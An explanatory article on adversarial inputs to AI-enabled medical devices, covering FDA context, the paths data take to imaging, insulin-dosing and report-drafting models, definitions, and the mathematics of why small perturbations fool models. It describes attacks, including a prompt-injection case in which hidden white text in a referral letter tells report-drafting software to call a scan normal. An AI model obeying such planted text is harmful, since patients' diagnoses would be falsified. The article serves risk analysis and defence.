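# Adversarial inputs to AI-enabled medical devices, and why safeguards cannot remove the risk

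## How AI-enabled medical devices turn outside data into results

An AI-enabled medical device is a product that regulators treat as a medical device and in which a trained model produces all or part of the result. Examples include software that flags a suspected bleed on a head scan, a unit that outlines possible polyps on a colonoscopy video, and a phone app that calculates how much insulin a person with diabetes should inject. Each depends on outside data, and the maker controls neither the patient nor most of the equipment that records, stores and forwards those data. An adversarial input is data that someone has made or chosen so that the model gives a wrong result where a competent human reader of the same data would not. Researchers have built such inputs against many kinds of medical model, and no known safeguard blocks them all while leaving the device useful.

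How much this matters for a given device depends on what the model does with the numbers it receives and who can access them beforehand.

### What makes software a medical device

In the United States, Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines medical devices by their intended use. It covers products whose makers intend them to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies it to software as well as physical instruments. In August 2026, the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI, meaning models that produce text or images. The paper kept the 201(h) definition and added only that the generative model must be integral to the device's output or functionality, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

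It is not always obvious which software counts as a medical device. In 2024 Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature that turns users' readings into wellness recommendations. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reports that the company said the feature needed no submission to the FDA. Software that advises clinicians can also fall outside the definition of a device. One condition is that the clinician can check the basis for a recommendation and does not rely mainly on it. The FDA kept that condition in its January 2026 guidance, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq.

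Some devices are only software and run on an ordinary computer or phone. One is d-Nav, an insulin-dosing app that *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) uses as an example throughout. Other makers sell the software with their own hardware, as with GI Genius, a unit that finds polyps during colonoscopy. Even then, the input can come from another company's equipment. The same paper lists the endoscope camera that feeds GI Genius among its third-party components.

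The FDA keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorized. Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) counts 1,614 entries after the update of 4 September 2026, of which 1,230, or 76%, were in radiology. Cardiovascular devices were second with 154. Older totals still circulate, such as the 1,357 in Lunde's *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), which comes from the list as it stood in early December 2025. Authorizations have risen steeply in recent years, from 42 in the two decades to 2015 to 335 in 2025 alone, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

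The total is approximate. The FDA compiles the list by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, so it misses devices whose summaries lack them. An entry shows that a product may be sold but doesn't prove that hospitals use it. Authorization usually doesn't involve a new clinical trial. According to Mesko's figures, 1,553 of the 1,614 entries went through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

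In GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), Pouyan Golshani, a radiologist who analysed the list, suggests that radiology accounts for so many devices because it already had digital images, common file standards, and systems that carry scans to the person who reads them. Golshani's study did not test that explanation, but it is plausible. The same infrastructure that gave developers somewhere to put a model also determines who can access the model's input.

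### From numbers to a result

A computer stores a chest X-ray as a grid of brightness values, so an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is a million numbers. A glucose sensor that reports every five minutes produces 288 numbers a day. A model is a mathematical function that takes such a list of numbers and returns one or more numbers. In a device that looks for one disease, the model usually returns a score between 0 and 1, and the device raises a flag only if the score is above a threshold that the maker has fixed.

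Some devices use quite simple functions. Mitra and colleagues list a brain-injury device, BrainScope TBI, that runs on logistic regression, and a made-up example of that method with two inputs shows most of what one needs to know. Call the two measurements *a* and *b*. The model forms a weighted sum,

z = 1.2*a* + 0.8*b* − 3,

and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

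The numbers 1.2, 0.8 and −3 are the model's **parameters**. For a patient with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1.5, z is 0.6 and the score is about 0.65. With a threshold of 0.5, the device raises a flag. If *a* were 1.4 instead, the score would be 0.47 and the device would not raise a flag.

If you plot *a* and *b* on graph paper, the points that score exactly 0.5 form a straight line called the **decision boundary**. The device flags only the patients on one side of this line, so two patients with nearly identical values can get opposite results if the line runs between them. The maker can shift the boundary by changing the threshold. With a lower threshold, the device misses fewer sick patients but produces more false alarms.

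The **gradient** is a list of slopes, one for each input. Each slope is the rate at which the score changes when that input increases slightly and the others stay fixed. For the patient above, the slopes are about 0.27 for *a* and 0.18 for *b*, so a small change in *a* moves the score about 1.5 times as much as the same change in *b*. The gradient points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. Anyone who has the model's parameters can compute it exactly for any input values.

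Developers set the parameters by **training** the model on examples with known answers, such as X-rays that radiologists have already labelled, rather than by writing rules for what pneumonia looks like. They start with more or less arbitrary parameters, run the examples through the model, and measure how far the scores are from the labels. They then compute another gradient, this time of the error with respect to the parameters, and adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this process many times.

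Makers generally freeze the parameters before release, so a typical device does not learn from the patients it is used on. Later changes come from the maker. IntuitionLabs reports that about one in ten AI-enabled devices cleared in 2025 had a plan for such changes that the FDA had authorized in advance.

A neural network for X-rays does the same kind of arithmetic on a far larger scale. It stacks weighted sums in layers, with a simple nonlinear function between layers, and commonly has millions of parameters. Its decision boundary is a folded surface in a space with a million dimensions, one for each pixel, and no engineer can draw it or work out its shape from the parameters. Developers know how the model scores the examples they have tried, but it also returns a score for any other grid of the right size, even a photograph of a cat.

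Language models differ mainly in what goes in and comes out. The software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model uses the whole sequence so far to compute a score for every token that could come next. The software picks one of the high-scoring tokens, often with some randomness, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. A draft report takes several hundred such rounds. Models that also accept images convert patches of a scan into lists of numbers and place them in the same sequence as the words. This process has no single threshold to inspect, and it can produce two differently worded reports for the same patient.

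### A scan on its way to a classifier

Many problems with AI-enabled medical devices start with the input, even without an attacker. Mitra and colleagues cite an analysis of reports to the FDA about harm or malfunction in such devices. More than 80% of the events involved problems acquiring data, in which the device received either no data or wrong data.

In a mammogram, for example, the X-ray detector records the exposure, and the machine's own software turns the recording into a grid of pixels. The software saves the grid in DICOM, the standard medical image format, with a header that holds the patient's name, the date and the machine settings. At this stage, the data can be affected by the technologist who positions the patient and by the manufacturer's service engineers, who often connect remotely.

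The file then crosses the hospital network to the image archive, or PACS (picture archiving and communication system). Hospital IT staff and the archive's supplier have access to the archive, and other equipment shares the network. Some images come from outside the hospital, on discs that patients bring or as earlier scans that clinics send for comparison, and were made on machines that the hospital's staff have never calibrated. Mitra and colleagues name the archive server as a possible way for an attacker to reach MammoScreen, a breast-cancer detection program.

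Routing software forwards a copy of the data to the AI program, which runs on a hospital server or in a cloud. Using a cloud involves more parties. Chase, Coley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies* that a maker whose device runs partly in the cloud may become a partial operator of it, often on machines owned by a cloud provider that the FDA does not regulate.

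Before the model runs, the program typically crops the image, shrinks it and rescales its brightness. Nobody in the hospital normally looks at this processed version. If the model's score crosses the threshold, the program marks the image or moves the case up the radiologist's list. The radiologist still opens the original image, a human check that other devices lack. This check is weaker for triage software, because a scan that isn't flagged may wait for hours before anyone opens it.

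### A glucose reading on its way to a dose

A continuous glucose monitor has a thin filament under the skin that measures glucose in the fluid between cells. The wearer can unintentionally push the reading falsely low by sleeping on the sensor. A transmitter sends each value by Bluetooth to an app on the wearer's phone. In principle, anyone within radio range who can get past the pairing between transmitter and phone can interfere.

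The phone that receives the reading is a general-purpose computer running an operating system from one company and apps from dozens of others. The sensor's app sends the readings to its maker's cloud, where a dosing app such as d-Nav can collect them. The dosing app also accepts values that the patient types in from a finger-prick meter, and anyone who picks up the phone can enter values the same way. Some of d-Nav's components run on the phone, others may run in the cloud, and a separate part of the software serves the physician. The model then suggests a dose, which the patient injects.

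No radiologist reviews the result in this case. Mitra and colleagues note that patients use most such devices without continuous medical supervision, and a patient who gets a plausible number has little to check it against except how they feel and perhaps a second finger-prick. Chase and colleagues observe that hospital staff also have less control over equipment once it is in the home.

Closed-loop devices, such as automated insulin pumps, go a step further: they measure the patient and adjust treatment without a person approving each change. Mitra and colleagues reported in 2025 that the pumps then on the market did not use machine learning. Several used a control method that predicts glucose from a mathematical model, and engineers expect to add machine-learning components to it.

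### A patient record on its way to a draft report

The third path is the newest. Harrison.ai, a radiology software company, is developing a product that drafts a report for a radiologist to edit and approve. It uses the current image, relevant earlier images, the reports on earlier studies and the patient's clinical history.

Far more people contribute to those data than to the pixels of a single scan. The referring doctor types the reason for the examination. Nurses, pharmacists and specialists at several institutions have added notes over the years, clerks have scanned in letters from outside, and in many hospitals patients fill in intake forms and send messages that end up in the chart. The drafting software gathers some of this, combines it with the maker's instructions and passes everything to the model as one sequence of tokens. The model may come from another company. The Mondaq analysis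 lists dependence on third-party models, which the device maker may not fully control, among the FDA's concerns about generative devices.

When the radiologist signs the report, it goes into the record and can become part of the input for the next draft. An error the radiologist missed can therefore reach the model again months later in a signed report.

No product of this sort had FDA authorization by the autumn of 2026. Mesko found no generative device on the September list, and a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorized one. Several companies do have Breakthrough Device Designation, which speeds up development and review for products that may improve the diagnosis or treatment of serious conditions. In March 2026 the FDA granted it to Cognita Chest X-Ray, a model that drafts preliminary findings from chest images. Aidoc (2026) announced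 that its similar tool, First Read, received the designation in June. First Read shares its underlying architecture with an Aidoc product for abdominal CT scans that the FDA has cleared, but the cleared product sorts cases by urgency and does not write reports.

Harrison.ai received the FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation in late November, but designation does not clear a device for sale. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft Radiology* (2026), the company's announcement, describes the software as for investigational use only. It also reports that 16% of devices with the designation have received marketing authorization.

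## What counts as an adversarial input, and why it is called a systemic vulnerability

An adversarial input is one that someone makes or chooses in order to lead a model to a wrong result. A badly positioned mammogram, a glucose sensor that its wearer slept on or a mistaken note in a chart can also lead to a wrong result, but nobody intends it. Researchers have disagreed about what else the term requires. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem by taking photographs that a neural network classified correctly and changing the pixels so slightly that people saw no difference but the network gave a different label. Many later papers made the small change part of the definition.

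*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) drops that requirement. It adopts a definition in which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err, whether or not it resembles one that the model handles correctly. This is slightly too broad for medical devices because it includes plain lies. If someone sends a hospital another person's scan under a patient's name, the software and the radiologist will both be misled, and a better model would not help. The definition for medical devices therefore adds the condition about a competent human reader.

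### The parts of the definition

An exact statement needs an original input, a set of allowed changes, a wrong result and a threat model, meaning a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. Call the original input x. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) expresses the allowed changes as a function, T, that takes the original and returns every altered version the attacker may submit. An altered version x′ is a successful adversarial input if

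x′ is in T(x), and f(x′) ≠ h(x′),

where f(x′) is the device's result and h(x′) is the result, correct for this patient, that a competent reader would reach from the same data.

The two-measurement model with z = 1.2*a* + 0.8*b* − 3 shows how much depends on T. The patient with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1.5 has z = 0.6, and the device raises a flag because z is above zero. Suppose the attacker may shift each measurement by at most 0.25, and that no clinician would change their mind over a shift of that size. Lowering both measurements by the full amount reduces z the most, but only to 0.1, so the flag stays. If the allowance is 0.35 and the model is unchanged, the same move brings z down to −0.1 and the flag disappears.

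For images, researchers often let the attacker change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, such as 8/255 of the brightness range for a standard collection of small photographs. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) object in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* that this limit is mathematically convenient but doesn't reflect how real computers work. Someone who has permission to write to a file can usually change all of it, so there is little reason to expect them to make only small changes. The objection seems right for an intruder in an image archive. Experiments with tiny perturbations still show how fragile a model is, but they are a poor guide to what an attacker would do.

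Gilmer and colleagues describe the limits on an attacker more realistically, as a range. At one extreme, the attacker is given an input and can make only changes that nobody could detect, and at the other, the attacker can submit anything. Medical cases fall at various points in between. Someone tampering with a chest X-ray that a radiologist will open has to keep it recognisable as that patient's chest. Someone attaching scans to a fraudulent insurance claim can use any scan that looks real. Someone adding text to a chart that only software reads in full faces hardly any limit.

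Attacks also differ in the attacker's goal and knowledge of the model. A device that flags bleeds can miss one or raise a false alarm, and an attacker who wants a missed bleed gains nothing from a false alarm. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute the gradient exactly, whereas a black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs.

The role of the human reader is the least precise part of the definition. Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that people may be the best available approximation to the right answer without being the standard of truth. In medicine, a biopsy can show that even a unanimous reading by radiologists was wrong. Some devices may also produce results that no clinician could read from the raw data. For those, one can ask instead whether the change to the input gives a clinician any reason to expect a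 different result. Goodfellow also counts inputs that fail to fool the model as adversarial, because otherwise a model's error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition.

### Noise, unfamiliar data, poisoning, forgery and exploits

Random noise can push an input across the decision boundary, but it rarely pushes in the direction that crosses it most easily. Suppose uniformly random errors of up to 0.35 in either direction affect both measurements of the patient above. The flag then disappears about once in a hundred times, while an attacker who can change each measurement by up to the same amount removes it every time. The gap is usually far wider when the input is an image with a million pixels. Showing that a device tolerates noisy scans is therefore only weak evidence that it can withstand attacks.

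Unfamiliar patients and scanners cause errors even without an attacker. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance that the agency plans to finalize according to MedTech Dive, discusses this as data drift. Models depend heavily on their training data, so performance can decline when the patient population or the pattern of disease changes. Drift tends to affect many patients at once, which gives a manufacturer that monitors results some chance of noticing it, whereas an attacker can target a single patient.

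The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), distinguishes poisoning, in which someone alters the training examples or the model itself during training, from evasion, in which the attacker changes only the input the model receives in use. Adversarial inputs are a form of evasion. A backdoor attack combines the two. The attacker teaches the model during training to react to a particular mark, then puts that mark on an input later. Devices that keep learning after release are more exposed to poisoned data than those with frozen parameters, as Chase and colleagues note, but freezing the parameters does not prevent evasion.

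A forged input misstates the patient's condition and would mislead a human reader as well as a model. The remedy is to check where the data came from, for instance with a digital signature that the scanner attaches and the receiving software verifies. A signature can also help detect pixels altered in transit, but not an adversarial input that was in front of the scanner or camera when it recorded the data.

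An ordinary software exploit relies on a mistake in the code. For example, a scan file with a malformed header might crash the program that opens it, or make that program run the attacker's commands. An adversarial input can work even when all the code does what the programmers intended. The program opens the file and computes the weighted sums correctly, but the function the model learned gives the wrong score for those pixels. An attacker may well need both, using a software flaw to get into the archive and then altering pixels to change the score.

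### Ink, lies, painted tumours and hidden sentences

Dermatologists sometimes mark a suspicious mole with violet surgical ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports how this ink affected a melanoma classifier approved for the European market. The researchers photographed 130 lesions, 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, with and without ink. The classifier wrongly flagged 17 of the benign moles without ink, 58 with ink, and 3 after the researchers cropped the ink out. They suspect the model learned to associate ink with cancer because ink appeared more often on the melanomas in its training images.

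Rulers have a similar effect. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, digitally added scale bars from six sources to pictures of 130 lesions and ran them through a market-approved classifier. Four of the bars sharply increased false alarms, and with the worst one the classifier flagged every benign mole.

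Neither the ink nor the ruler is an adversarial input when a clinician adds it innocently, although a dermatologist would ignore both. The same ruler would be adversarial if a clinic that earns money from removals added it to get a positive result. It would also be adversarial if the clinic merely chose the photograph with the ruler from several honest ones, because the definition covers data that someone selected as well as data that someone made. The model receives identical numbers in every case, but including intent in the definition is useful because accidents and attacks occur at different rates and need different risk estimates. Their technical cause can be the same, so every accidental error of this kind also suggests a method to attackers.

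A patient who tells a symptom checker they have crushing chest pain when they don't has supplied a forged input, not an adversarial one, because a nurse reading the same answers would also send an ambulance. Suppose instead that the patient truthfully describes a mild cold and finds, by trying different phrasings, an odd wording that produces an urgent referral. That wording is adversarial because a nurse reading it would still recognise a cold.

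Painting a tumour into a scan is forgery if the result would convince a radiologist, and researchers have shown that this is possible with CT scans. If the alteration is so faint or crude that a radiologist would dismiss it, but the software still reports cancer, it is an adversarial input. The distinction therefore depends on the skill of both the forger and the radiologist, and some altered scans will fool one radiologist and not another. An attacker with full access to an archive may prefer forgery because it fools the radiologist as well as the software. Adversarial inputs suit an attacker who wants the radiologist to see nothing unusual, or who can't access the scan itself.

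In the last case, someone hides a sentence in a referral letter, perhaps in white type on a white page, telling any software that reads it to describe the scan as normal. The letter is an adversarial input because a doctor who noticed the sentence would not obey it. This kind of attack is called prompt injection, in which a language model treats data as an instruction. It doesn't involve small changes to pixels, and the attacker may not need a gradient. If the letter instead falsely stated that last month's scan was clear, it would be forged, because a doctor would have reason to believe it.

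### Why a patch does not remove it

Spring and colleagues worked at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports of security flaws. They distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which leaves the flaw in place but makes it harder to exploit or limits the damage. They also sort vulnerabilities by level, according to whether the flaw is in how an administrator configured a product, the code of one implementation, a protocol that many products share, or an algorithm.

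Some versions of TensorFlow, a widely used library for building models, contained a buffer overflow, a coding mistake that lets data spill into memory where they do not belong. Such a flaw gets an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Programmers correct the code, and users remove the flaw by installing the new version. A hospital can check the version number to see whether it is affected.

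In March 2020 CERT/CC published a note, VU#425163, about an algorithm-level flaw in neural networks trained by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters step by step. CERT/CC wrote that such a model, as people normally use it, "can always be fooled or manipulated" by an adversary who can interact with it. The effort needed ranged from seconds to weeks on ordinary computers. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution, and recommended training on attacked examples and adding conventional layers of protection around the model. It said this training makes attacks much harder but does not guarantee that none will succeed.

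The note's formal statement, that one can find an x′ closer to x than "some arbitrary" distance but with a different label, is too strong if it means any distance at all. In the example above, no shift smaller than 0.3 per measurement removes the patient's flag. An ordinary neural network also leaves some margin around any input that does not lie exactly on a decision boundary. The practical problem is that this margin is often too thin for a person to notice a change that crosses it.

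Some algorithm flaws can be avoided or managed. Spring and colleagues compare the flaw in training by gradient descent with one in MD5, a method for computing digital fingerprints of files. MD5 has a CVE entry because attackers can make two files with the same fingerprint, and engineers dealt with this by moving to other methods. Spring and colleagues also compare the flaw with the way computers round decimal numbers, which causes errors that programmers know how to handle safely. They could point to no known secure method for training by gradient descent. Under the CVE catalogue's rules, that would justify one entry for the algorithm rather than one for each affected product. Several of their colleagues thought the problem belonged in a list of weakness types instead, partly because nobody owns gradient descent and so nobody is responsible for repairing it.

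The Common Weakness Enumeration, a list maintained by MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, has included this weakness since 2018 as *CWE-1039*. The entry covers products that use machine learning or a similar mechanism to recognise complex inputs but do not properly detect or handle inputs designed to be misrecognised. MITRE classifies it as a "class", meaning a weakness that is typically independent of any particular language or technology, and attributes it to choices made during optimisation. The current version of the entry also mentions language models.

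The mitigations that MITRE lists do not show that a careful maker can achieve adequate detection or handling, though the entry's official title, which begins "Inadequate Detection or Handling", could suggest it. They include transforming inputs before the model receives them and defensive distillation, a way of retraining a network to make it less sensitive. CERT/CC had already warned that such preprocessing does not work against an attacker who knows about it, and NIST describes an attack that worked against defensive distillation. These are mitigations in the sense used by Spring and colleagues, and some are weak.

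The vulnerability is systemic because it comes from how a whole class of systems works, and no single correction removes it. Gilmer and colleagues note that adversaries can fool hand-written rules and human experts as well as trained models. But a programmer can read a hand-written rule and see what it ignores, while a trained model's failures may not show up even in careful testing on held-out data.

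In their April 2026 MITRE paper on medical devices, Chase and colleagues instead emphasize that many AI systems are stochastic, so the same input can produce different outputs, and that engineers cannot trace an error step by step as they can in conventional code. As a result, they argue, no one can be completely confident that a solution will work every time. That is a fair description of a language model that drafts reports, but randomness is not the source of the weakness. The two-measurement model returns the same score for the same patient every time, and an attacker can still remove the flag. If anything, a deterministic classifier is easier to attack, because an input that works once will work again on every device with the same parameters and preprocessing. Removing the randomness would make errors easier to reproduce and investigate, but it would not move the decision boundary.

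### The argument in four premises

The case that some risk must remain can be set out as follows.

1. The device must respond to data that its maker does not control.
2. Its model errs on some acceptable-looking inputs, and nobody can list them all.
3. Someone with a motive can influence the data and find such inputs.
4. No available measure closes off all of those inputs while the device stays useful.

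Therefore, some risk from adversarial inputs remains after the maker has applied every available safeguard.

The conclusion follows only if the premises all hold for at least one input. The model must get that input wrong, an attacker must be able to find and deliver it, and the safeguards must let it through. A classifier might have countless errors that require exact control of individual pixels, but these would be of little use to an attacker who can only write in the referral letter. Someone therefore has to show, for any particular device, that such an input exists. The conclusion also does not establish the size of the risk, since it would be true both of a device that attackers defeat every week and of one that nobody will ever attack.

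Premise 1 is close to true by definition, since a device that did not use the patient's data would be pointless. The FDA also accepts that makers cannot completely control the environments in which people use their devices. A maker can reduce the exposure, for example by selling the sensor and the software as one sealed unit, but the sensor still takes its input from the patient, whom the maker does not control.

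Premise 2 rests on the lack of a specification as well as the enormous number of possible inputs. With 256 brightness levels, the number of possible images of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has about 2.4 million digits. Computers also add numbers from a vast range of possible pairs, but engineers can prove that an adding circuit is right for all of them because they can write down what addition is. Nobody has written down what a melanoma looks like in terms of pixels, so the model can only be checked against more examples, which cannot cover every possible image. In the skin studies, cropping the image dealt with the ink once researchers had identified it, but that left the makers no closer to a complete list of such problems. There is also no obvious reason why four scale bars caused trouble and two did not.

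Premise 3 combines access, skill and motive, and it varies most between devices. NIST reports that recent black-box methods can typically defeat a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers may not need those methods. In one study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, researchers examined 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. These figures come from outside medicine, where the rewards and the opportunities for repeated attempts are different. The premise is also only that someone could attack, not that anyone is likely to.

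The argument depends mostly on premise 4, and the word "useful" is essential to that premise. A device that rejects every input is immune to adversarial ones, and a device that flags every patient is immune to attacks meant to hide a disease. Real safeguards also sacrifice some usefulness, though less. NIST describes an inherent trade-off between a model's robustness to attack and its accuracy, and when a hospital gives up accuracy, patients whom no one is attacking get less accurate results. The best way to challenge the argument would be to find a measure that stops every deliverable attack on some device while keeping the device useful. That may be possible for a simple device with a few inputs and tight physical limits on each.

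### What "no defence works" can mean

People who say that nothing works against adversarial inputs may mean that no defence has worked so far, that no defence could ever work, or that no defence can be shown to work completely. The evidence for these three claims is very different.

The claim that no defence has worked is true only if "worked" means stopping every adversarial input on a useful model. NIST describes how researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and how another team later circumvented 13 published defences with attacks designed for each. But it also lists some approaches that have proved resilient, including training on adversarial examples and methods that prove a result is stable under perturbations up to a stated size. These reduce the risk but have drawbacks. Past failures are also weak evidence about future defences, because the next one may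 differ from all the earlier ones.

The claim that safeguards cannot remove the risk needs a proof, and existing proofs do not establish it. According to NIST, mathematical results that set limits on widely used mitigations have begun to appear, but these do not rule out other techniques. The definition of an adversarial input also gives a reason to doubt the claim. An input counts as adversarial only if a competent human reader would get it right, so a system that always agreed with such readers would have no adversarial inputs. Gilmer and colleagues cite evidence that perturbations can fool people who have little time to look, but no one has shown that a machine could not match a careful radiologist on every scan that a radiologist can read.

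The claim about proof is the best supported at present. NIST states that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that some cryptography has. When researchers can prove something about a model, the proof covers only a stated set of changes, and an attacker can make changes outside that set. Testing cannot replace a proof, because a device that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one. Even if someone built a perfect defence, they could not show that it was perfect. Chase and colleagues are making this claim when they deny that there can be complete confidence in a solution. CERT/CC's report that it knew of no practical solution belongs with the historical claim.

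Premise 4 is about available measures, so it needs only the historical claim in its strict sense. It would still hold if a complete defence turned out to be possible in principle, but not if makers had one they could use. A regulator deciding whether to allow a device on the market depends more on the claim about proof, because the regulator cannot tell from a submission whether a defence is perfect or merely good unless its perfection has been demonstrated.

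## Why trained models can be fooled by small changes

In the two-measurement example, an attacker had to lower both numbers by 0.3 (15% of one and 20% of the other) to remove the flag, and a clinician might well notice that. Models that read images can be fooled by far smaller changes. The reasons bear directly on premise 2, that the model errs on some acceptable-looking inputs and nobody can list them all. Researchers have found more fundamental causes than bugs in a few badly trained networks, which better engineering would remove, but they disagree about how much each cause contributes.

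### Many tiny changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that small changes can fool even a plain weighted sum, provided it has many inputs. Researchers had earlier speculated that the complexity of neural networks was the cause.

Take an image of 10,000 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 1, and a model that forms a weighted sum z and squeezes it into a score, as before. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. For this image z is −1, so the score is about 27%. The attacker may change each pixel by 0.02, roughly five steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. They brighten the pixels with positive weights and darken the others, so each change raises z by 0.0002. No single pixel matters, but all 10,000 push the same way:

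10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2.

The sum z rises from −1 to 1 and the score from 27% to 73%. With a threshold of 50%, the device now raises a flag.

If a coin toss instead decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.02, the effects on z mostly cancel. The typical shift in z is √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02, which moves the score by less than half a percentage point.

With n inputs and weights of equal size, the attacker's shift is √n times as large as a typical random shift. This ratio is 100 for this image and 1,000 for a million-pixel image, but only about 17 for a day's 288 glucose readings and 1.4 for two measurements. Results about image models therefore do not carry over directly to devices with few inputs.

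This calculation is exact for a model that is a weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the test digits. They then made each pixel lighter or darker by a quarter of the brightness range, choosing whichever pushed the model toward the wrong answer. The model misclassified 99% of the altered digits, although people could still read them. Deep networks are more complicated, but their designers build them from parts that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs, changed its answer when the researchers altered each pixel by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

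The linear explanation also accounts for why an input made to fool one model often fools another. Models trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights, so the same small changes add up in both. Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of digits to fool a deep network, then gave them to a much simpler model. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. An attacker without access to a device's parameters may therefore be able to develop an attack on a substitute model.

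The explanation is not exactly right for deep networks. Many networks are made of a vast number of linear pieces joined at creases, and the explanation assumes that the original image and the attacked one lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the measured paths between such images crossed many pieces, typically more than paths in random directions did. The explanation may still be a good approximation, since a surface with many small facets can be nearly flat overall.

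### What a test with random noise reveals

In the 10,000-pixel example, if each pixel were randomly raised or lowered by 0.02, z would have to shift by fifty times the typical amount to reach the decision boundary. The probability of that is less than one in 10^500, so testing with random noise of this size would never reveal the problem. Training on noisy images hardly helps either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks with two kinds of random noise, and these networks still misclassified 86% and 90% of attacked digits, compared with 89% for a similar network trained without noise.

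Testing with much stronger noise reveals more about how close the nearest error is. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses a simple relation for linear models. If the model errs on 1% of noisy copies of an image, the nearest error lies at a distance of 2.33 times the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel. The example model's error rate reaches 1% only when that standard deviation is about 0.43, nearly half the full brightness range. That much noise would make a scan look like static on an old television, but an attacker needs to change each pixel by only 0.01 to reach the boundary.

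Ford and colleagues then measured networks trained on photographs and found the nearest errors at roughly the distances the linear relation predicts. This supports the linear explanation as an approximation. Nearby errors are therefore unsurprising in a model that still fails on very noisy images, and the noise level at which the model starts to fail gives a rough idea of how close those errors are.

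### Rare errors lie close to most inputs

The linear explanation applies to one kind of model, but several theorems assume nothing about the model and rely instead on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

Suppose each input is a list of 10,000 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An input's length, the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers, is typically about 100. Suppose also that the model errs on 1% of inputs. The defender wants those inputs to be as far as possible from the rest.

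The best arrangement puts all the errors beyond a flat boundary. For example, the model could be wrong exactly when the first number exceeds 2.33, which happens for 1% of inputs. Even then, the first number is above zero for half of all inputs, and an attacker can turn any of those into an error by raising that number by at most 2.33. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality shows that no other arrangement does better. So for any model with this error rate, at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 units of an error, a small distance compared with the typical input's length of 100.

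Making the model more accurate increases the distance only slightly. At one error in a million, it rises to 4.75. For the distance to reach 10, a tenth of the typical length, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 10^23.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved a similar bound for points on a sphere and tested it with an artificial task, in which a network had to decide whether a point in 500 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million random test points. But a search guided by the gradient found errors on the spheres themselves, on average 0.18 from a random starting point on the inner sphere. Even the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the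 same search found no errors.

Two other theorems hold even if the model makes no errors on ordinary inputs. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) assume that images come from a smooth generator, a function that turns a list of d random normal numbers into an image and turns similar lists into similar images. If the generator never stretches distances by more than a factor of L, then over 80% of images lie within a distance of 2L of an image that the classifier labels differently. With suitable scaling, a typical image has a length of about √d, so this change is relatively small when d is large and L is not. They also proved that two classifiers that rarely disagree share many of these changes, which helps explain why attacks can transfer between models even when their weights are not similar.

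The theorem in Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, applies to images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. It considers a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate the result as follows. An image from that class is either misclassified already or within distance ε of an image with a different label, with probability at least

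1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

Here U measures how densely the images of the class are clustered, and is 1 if they are spread evenly over all possible images. In that case, at least 99.3% of images are within a distance of 1. In a 10,000-pixel image, a distance of 1 equals a change of 0.01 to every pixel.

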